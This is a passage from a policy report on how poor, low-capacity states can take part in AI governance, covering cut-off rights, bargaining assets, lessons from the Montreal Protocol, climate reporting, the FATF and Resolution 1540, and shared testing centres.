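Any government can stop using an AI service it pays for, but to do so in practice it needs a contract that lets it suspend the service without a penalty and get its data back in a usable form. Suppliers of other software should also have to disclose whether their products rely on the service's AI model, because a hospital's booking system may send requests to it without the health ministry knowing.

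Banks and phone companies have their own contracts for AI services, so the government needs a law before it can order them to stop using them. The law has to specify who may give the order, on what evidence and for how long, and which court can overturn it. Court review matters in countries such as Uganda, where the government shut down the internet around the 2021 election and could use a power over AI services in the same way.

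To carry out the order, technicians would cancel the digital keys that connect each system to the model and revoke any permissions an agent holds over email or payment accounts. They could also block the service's addresses at the country's internet gateways, though some users would bypass the block through foreign connections. An open-weight model on a local machine would keep running until someone switched it off.

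None of this would have protected the hacked bank in the example. If the agent runs on a computer in another country, the attack will continue even if Barbados cuts off its own access to the model. Only the developer, the company hosting the agent or their governments can stop it at the source. Mottley's cut-off right therefore protects a country from services it uses, but a separate emergency contact at each developer would do more against attacks from outside.

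Cutting off a useful service can also do harm. Suppose Oriba's clinics see 20,000 people a day with a chatbot sorting patients, but could see only 12,000 without it. A ten-day cut-off would delay 80,000 consultations, some of them urgent. The developer would know that the health minister would hesitate to give the order unless the danger was severe.

Oriba could reduce that cost by keeping paper forms, training staff to work without the chatbot and having a simpler model ready on its own machines. The same preparations would help if the supplier or a foreign government ended the service, as happened with Fable 5. Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, raised this concern in September, asking whether small states could "rely on it when our people need it most" (The Tribune, *Bastian*, 2026).

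### What poor states can bargain with

The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council in September that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in making (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). To gain a larger role in setting standards, these countries need to control something that developers or powerful governments would miss if it were withheld.

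| Asset | Can a state withhold it? | What could replace it? | Who could use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly votes | Yes | Small groups and bilateral deals | A large bloc |
| Minerals | Partly | Other producers, stocks, new materials | Congo alone; others together |
| Energy and land | Yes | Sites in richer countries | One state with spare power |
| Users | Yes, at a cost to them | Users elsewhere | A bloc with a large market |
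| Language data | Only if unpublished | Speakers abroad, public text | A bloc or the speakers themselves |

Poor states already use their votes better than any other asset. The G77 has enough members to reach a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if they all agree. The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel despite American opposition. But no vote can make a donor pay into a voluntary fund or a company open its model. When asked in Geneva how the UN could offer the global South more than "a performative seat at the table", Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, began by conceding that the UN is only the sum of its 193 members, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

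Minerals look like a stronger asset, and the Congo has shown that a poor state can withhold one. It mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it pushed up prices by stopping exports and then imposing quotas. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a ban would hurt carmakers long before it hurt AI developers. Foreign companies do most of the mining in Africa, as Okolo notes, and armed groups control some of the Congo's other mines. The African Union has a joint minerals strategy, but its members have not formally ratified it.

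A state with cheap electricity could attach conditions to a data centre, such as free computing time for its universities. The host can ask for more once the company has spent money on the site and can no longer easily go elsewhere, but changing the terms will deter the next investor. Most low-income countries have no electricity to spare, so whatever they sell to a data centre is taken from homes and clinics.

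Few poor countries have enough paying customers for a developer to worry about losing them. If a tenth of Oriba's nine million people used a chatbot and the company earned $5 a year from each, leaving would cost the company $4.5 million a year, while users in Oriba would lose the service at once. A rule shared by African countries would be harder to ignore, especially for companies that expect the continent's market to grow.

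Developers have shown the most interest in language data. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier developers, set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own languages (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Developers can already copy public text and hire speakers abroad, so only new material, such as recordings of patients talking to nurses, can be withheld, and it often belongs to communities or universities rather than the state. Many languages also cross borders. If Tanzania refused to supply Swahili recordings, a company could collect them in Kenya. Malagasy is spoken largely in Madagascar, but the market for it is small.

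The most promising trade is probably a modest one, with several countries offering well-made language data in return for cheaper access to AI models and the right to test each new version before its release. They would have to agree the terms before handing over the data, because they cannot take it back.

### What joining costs

Some of the work of taking part still falls on the same few officials. Attending the four AI meetings of 2026 would take Oriba's one specialist 64 days. If applications and progress reports for a Global Fund grant took another 40 days a year, the meetings and the grant would together take up 47% of her working year. The grant would be worth that time only if it soon paid for a colleague.

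Dependence on a supplier is harder to measure. After the June order, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball told Axios that the government was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, thinks the order will hinder American exports because many countries already want more control over their own AI. A poor country whose clinics rely on a donated American model is less able than a rich one to pay for an alternative, and a Chinese data centre would only change whom it depends on. Huawei has promised more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, and Chinese firms are financing ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as American firms are, according to Okolo.

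Accepting such help can look like taking sides between the United States and China. The US-led Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit. In July, 29 countries, ten of them African, signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Costa Rica and El Salvador, which have both led parts of the UN's work on AI, joined Pax Silica.

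The rivalry between the United States and China also gives poor countries a choice of offers. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) warns that the United States is leaving China to build influence through capacity-building, which gives Washington a reason to offer more. A government can take Chinese equipment and American training as long as neither side objects. UN channels are safer where they exist. Ethiopia and Rwanda were among the first 14 countries to nominate institutions for a UN-backed capacity-building network, alongside China and India, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. But that network mainly shares knowledge and cannot replace a data centre.

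Safety rules can also make AI more expensive. If every country requires its own $50,000 test, a start-up that expects to sell $30,000 worth of farming advice in Oriba won't enter that market. Participants in a February meeting wanted countries to recognise one another's rules partly to spare developing countries this burden, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

Limits on open-weight models could cost poor countries more, because commercial alternatives often have high licence fees, as the United Nations report points out. Yet poor countries are also badly prepared for criminals who download a dangerous model. They have good reason to support limits tied to specific abilities, such as designing pathogens, and to oppose limits based only on a model's size or on who made it.

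## Rules and support that a low-capacity state can use

A duty to test models or report incidents requires staff time, which is often scarcer than money in a poor country. Negotiators of older agreements faced the same problem with other duties, and four of their solutions now have results to compare. The solutions differ in how much a weak state must do and who pays for it.

### Extra time and paid staff under the Montreal Protocol

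The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ones per person each year got a ten-year grace period. During that time they could increase their use, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. Rich countries gave up chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known group, by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

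Since 1991 richer countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. It might pay to refit a refrigerator factory or to teach customs officers to spot smuggled gas. The Fund has approved 10,584 projects and $4.5 billion in grants, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It also helps pay for a small ozone office in almost every developing country, so there are still staff to issue import licences and submit yearly data after a project ends. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that spends the money. In 2025 Lesotho and Togo, both LDCs, held two of those seats (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

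A 2016 amendment extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Fund offers countries that use small amounts a fixed sum for their first 10% cut. The sum ranges from $135,000 for a country that uses under 15 tonnes a year in repairs to $360,000 for one that uses 300 to 360 tonnes. The government promises to make the cut without asking for more money, and reports on each instalment before it gets the next.

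According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and almost all have met their first HFC targets (*The Kigali Amendment*, 2026). Some are struggling, however. The campaign group EIA (2025) found that 14 of 122 countries had recently used more HFCs than their baseline, although eight of the 14 already had approved plans. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, but $335 million of that was left over from earlier years, since even a well-run fund can collect money faster than countries can spend it.

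An AI agreement could copy the ozone offices cheaply. Employing two officials in each of the 25 low-income countries, at $30,000 a year each, would cost $1.5 million a year, compared with the $1 billion or more that Guterres wants for his AI fund.

### Climate reports at a state's discretion

The Paris Agreement requires governments to report every two years on their emissions and progress with their climate plans. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, but least developed countries and small island states may submit theirs "at their discretion". Other developing countries may use simpler methods or leave out some detail if they explain why. The Agreement also requires support for this work but does not specify how much or who must pay.

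The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) found that 88 of 195 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their first transparency report by the deadline. The total had reached 140 by 17 November 2026, according to the UNFCCC. Least developed countries and small island states lag well behind other developing countries. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) counted reports from 27 of about 75 of them (36%) by June 2026, compared with 64 from the other developing countries (about four in five).

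The 48 or so LDCs and small islands that have not reported have not broken the rule, because reporting is optional for them. Despite the low rate, some states do report when they don't have to. Only 15 LDCs and small islands had reported a year earlier, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025), and 12 more did so over the following year with no deadline to meet. Guyana, a small island developing state in UN terms, was the second country in the world to report, eight months early.

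Discretion has a drawback, because climate funds look for good data before they approve large investments. Discretion also did little to relieve the shortage of staff and money. The Commonwealth Secretariat puts the grants for its members' reports at about $14.9 million, roughly $300,000 for each developing member, and found that the money often came late. Among the members that missed the deadline, some had been slow to recruit a coordinator and others had never written such a report.

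The second climate reports are due on 31 December 2026, and LDCs and small island states may again submit theirs at their discretion, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. For AI, this design would suit a yearly summary of incidents, which loses little if it arrives in March instead of December, but not an alert about an attack in progress.

### The money-laundering grey list

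The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Few poor countries belong to it, but nearly every government has promised to follow its standards. The FATF can put a country with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until the country completes an agreed plan.

In 2008 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published guidance advising low-capacity countries to assess their risks and begin with the most important measures. It did not change the standard, so a government that followed the advice could still be listed for what it had postponed. More than a third of the least developed countries have been on the list at some point, according to IFC Review's *A united front*. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* explains that these rules compete with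 food, health and basic security for officials' time. It adds that many of the rules address threats that matter more to rich financial centres than to countries troubled by gold smuggling.

Listing carries no formal sanction, but foreign banks may cut credit lines or payment services, which makes moving money more expensive, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, by the law firm White & Case, summarises several attempts to measure the harm. One found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, and another that payments from abroad fell by up to 10%. The largest estimate deserves some caution because banks may react while evaluators are still at work, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the weaknesses behind it.

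Since October 2024, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has prioritized its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It gives a least developed country low priority unless members agree that the country poses a significant risk (FATF 2024). Two low-income countries left the FATF's grey list in October 2025, Mozambique after three years and Burkina Faso after more than four.

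A public list of countries with weak AI controls would probably do similar harm. Cloud companies and banks would avoid the listed countries as a precaution, whatever the list was meant to do.

### Help on request under Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, binds every member state, so Chad has the same duties as France. Governments must outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure dangerous materials and control exports.

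A state that wants support describes what it needs, and a Security Council committee passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered help. The committee has no fund of its own to meet requests, so a state gets help only if a donor is interested, and many requests have not been matched with a provider. A useful request also has to specify the missing law, scanner or training, and specifying this takes some of the expertise that the state lacks.

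By the committee's 2022 review, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent it at least one report, some more than ten years late. The reports mostly list laws and agencies, so they are weak evidence of whether a border guard would recognise a centrifuge part.

| Design | Lighter duty | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ten-year delay | Fund for extra costs and staff | 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
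| Paris climate reports | LDCs and small islands choose when to report | Project grants, often late | 36% of those states had reported by June 2026 |
| FATF | Low priority for listing since 2024 | Advice and regional training | Over a third of LDCs listed at some point |
| Resolution 1540 | None | Matching of requests with donors | Nearly all have reported, with uncertain effect on controls |

Replacing a refrigerant is easier than policing money or weapons, so the Protocol's design does not fully explain its better record. But of the four, only the Protocol combined a fixed later deadline with steady pay for the officials who had to meet it.

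### Why capacity-building often fails

Money alone would not have been enough. *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes governments that copy the form of successful institutions without their function. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have the colours of venomous ones. Donors can check within a year whether a country has passed a law or opened an agency, but not whether the agency works. Governments therefore pass laws and open agencies, and the aid continues. Uganda once got almost full marks from the monitoring group Global Integrity for its anti-corruption laws, but the gap between law and practice there was among the widest in the world.

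The book's neatest evidence comes from *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, for which Alberto Chong and colleagues (2014) sent ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries. All of these countries had agreed, under an international postal convention, to return such letters promptly. About 60% came back, after more than six months on average. Some countries returned every letter and others returned none, although the same rule applied to all of them and their postal workers wore similar uniforms.

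Andrews and colleagues also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving an institution more work than it can yet do. Officials who cannot meet a demanding rule learn to fill in the forms anyway, and they keep doing so after the project ends. A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan followed a similar course. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster (2008) report that a charity began recording whether government nurses came to work, and the health administration agreed to dock the pay of the worst absentees. Attendance rose sharply at first. Then the administration allowed the nurses more and more "exempt days", and after 18 months the scheme had no effect.

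Climate reporting shows a milder form of the problem. Many developing countries told the UNFCCC that they rely on foreign consultants for the technical work, have only a handful of trained people at home, and receive funding project by project. A consultant can deliver a complete report and leave the ministry no better able to write the next one. In AI, a Saudi training programme presented as a success in a UN-backed network has taught 6,000 women from 86 countries, with an 89% completion rate, according to Digital Watch. That rate is good for a 26-hour course, but it doesn't measure whether any government now handles incidents better.

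Andrews and colleagues recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying something small and adjusting it as they learn. For AI, a ministry might first make sure that a single security alert leads to a repair before drafting a law to create an AI safety institute. The evidence for this approach is mostly individual cases, and it is thinner than the evidence for the diagnosis. The approach also requires donors to pay before anyone can tell them what they will get.

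### A shared testing centre

A country with too few specialists can share them with its neighbours. Wiaterek and colleagues propose a regional task force for this. They argue that national AI governance takes 12 to 24 months or more to build, and that the task force could start sooner and cost less. As national units matured, they would take over the local tests, and the task force would only exchange methods.

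Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, tried something similar when COVID-19 emerged. At the start of February 2020, the only laboratories in Africa that could test for the new coronavirus were in Senegal and South Africa. The agency brought laboratory staff from more than a dozen countries to the Pasteur Institute in Dakar for a short course and helped supply test kits. Within about two months, more than 40 African countries could test. They learned quickly because most already had laboratories that used the same technique for other viruses. Few have a comparable base for testing AI models, so an AI centre would have to do the tests itself for longer.

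Four LDCs tried pooling on a smaller scale in May 2026. Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda asked for experts to review their climate reports together in Kigali, in the same week as practical training, according to the Rwanda Environment Management Authority's *African LDCs to host first-ever centralized review of transparency reports in Rwanda*. The Commonwealth Secretariat, which helped with the event, believes it cut costs and improved the reviews. Testers from several countries could also meet to try one chatbot in all their languages.

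### Shared negotiators and recognised tests

In 1997, Caribbean governments set up a joint office for trade talks, the Caribbean Regional Negotiating Machinery. Its specialists negotiated a trade agreement with the European Union that most of the region signed in October 2008. None of the smaller islands could have assembled such a team alone. But Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, attacked the agreement and signed it late and reluctantly, and in 2009 governments moved the office into the secretariat of the Caribbean Community, their regional organisation. A shared AI office would need written instructions from its members before each meeting, and a rule on what its staff may say when members disagree.

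Recognizing other countries' tests requires even less. In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new drugs together through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, which has since spread across southern Africa. One country's experts review a company's file, another country's experts check the review, and the group agrees on a recommendation. Each regulator then makes its own decision. The scheme spares a small regulator most of the technical work, but companies still have to apply to each country separately and often skip the smallest markets.

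The same arrangement would help the start-up that expected $30,000 in sales from a country demanding a $50,000 test. If ten countries recognised one test and each added a $3,000 check in its own language, the cost per country would be

$50,000 ÷ 10 + $3,000 = $8,000

A state can safely recognize a test result only for the same version of the model and a similar use. For example, a test of farming advice in Swahili reveals little about medical advice in Somali.

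All these arrangements rely on a few stronger members. In February 2020 the rest of Africa depended on two laboratories, and in ZaZiBoNa the regulators with the most assessors do most of the reviews. An AI centre in Nairobi would naturally test Swahili before Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic. Politics can also end an arrangement. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all low-income, left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025, which put their place in its joint agencies in doubt. Smaller members should therefore get a guaranteed number of testing days each year and their own copies of the results. Opening the agreement to countries outside the political bloc would also protect them if they left it.

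### Three officials and 480 days

Suppose Velaru is a fragile state whose digital ministry has three officials for AI and cybersecurity. A working year has 220 days, but each official loses about 60 to insecurity, power cuts and urgent work for the minister. That leaves 160 days each, or 480 in all.

| Task | How the time is used | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Half a day on each of 240 office days, plus 12 incidents at 5 days each | 180 |
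| Procurement checks | 10 contracts at 12 days each | 120 |
| One coalition | 12 monthly calls at 2 days each, plus 16 days on joint positions | 40 |
| One forum | Preparation, attendance and report | 16 |
| Handover notes and cross-training | Each official learns another's job | 44 |
| Reserve | Emergencies | 80 |
| **Total** | | **480** |

Velaru's first priority is the contact point, as in other low-income states, but it is open only during office hours, so a regional centre has to take calls at night. Procurement gets the next largest share because an official can prevent harm directly by refusing a bad contract, without needing anyone else's agreement. Velaru's coalition is the LDC Group at the UN. Its forum is the Global Dialogue, because the 2027 session is in New York, where Velaru already has diplomats who can attend without flying in.

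The officials should turn down several things that will look attractive:

- an AI safety institute of their own, which would need more people than the whole unit has
- all other AI summits, at 16 days each, unless a coalition partner can share notes
- any declaration that requires regular reports, unless Velaru may choose the date or someone pays for the work
- a broad AI law copied from Europe, which nobody in Velaru could enforce
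- tests for biological or chemical weapons
- a grant with 40 days of paperwork a year, unless it soon pays for a fourth official

If one of the three staff leaves, 320 days remain. The contact point and procurement take 300 of them, so the other 20 should go to the coalition, whose members can speak for Velaru at the forum. The unit should write down these priorities in advance. Otherwise the remaining two staff will probably drop whatever work no foreign visitor is waiting on, which is usually the contact point.

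### Whether lighter duties create havens

Companies and criminals look for weak rules, so an exemption for poor states might attract the activity that a safety regime is meant to control. Podar and colleagues compare weak regulation in one country to a hole in a bucket. Their example is the contaminated Chinese milk of 2008, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans.

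Shipping is a closer parallel. Liberia, a low-income country, has one of the largest ship registries in the world. Most of the ships' owners are foreign, and a company in the American state of Virginia runs the registry. A government that needs money could sell AI developers a lenient licence in much the same way.

The best protection is to lighten the government's duties but not the company's. Velaru may report late or ask a regional centre to inspect on its behalf, but a developer that trains a frontier model there should face the same requirements as in California. The Montreal Protocol had a similar safeguard, under which a developing country lost its grace period if its use of controlled substances rose above 0.3 kilograms per person. The FATF's $10 billion threshold has a similar purpose. An AI agreement could require full inspection of any data centre above a set level of computing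 power, wherever it is located.

Richer states can also enforce rules at their own borders. European ports have jointly inspected foreign ships since 1982, whatever flag they fly, and can detain unsafe ones, so a lenient registry is less useful to a shipowner. Governments with large markets could likewise refuse models whose developers avoided testing. Tom Keatinge of RUSI similarly wanted the FATF's reform to be accompanied by higher standards for the international financial centres that help illicit money move (*FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, RUSI, 2024).

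These measures do not stop a criminal with a downloaded model in a country without a cybercrime unit. A strict duty would not stop him either, because the government has nobody to carry it out. Its only effect would be a false report of compliance, which would make other countries slower to send help or strengthen their own defences.
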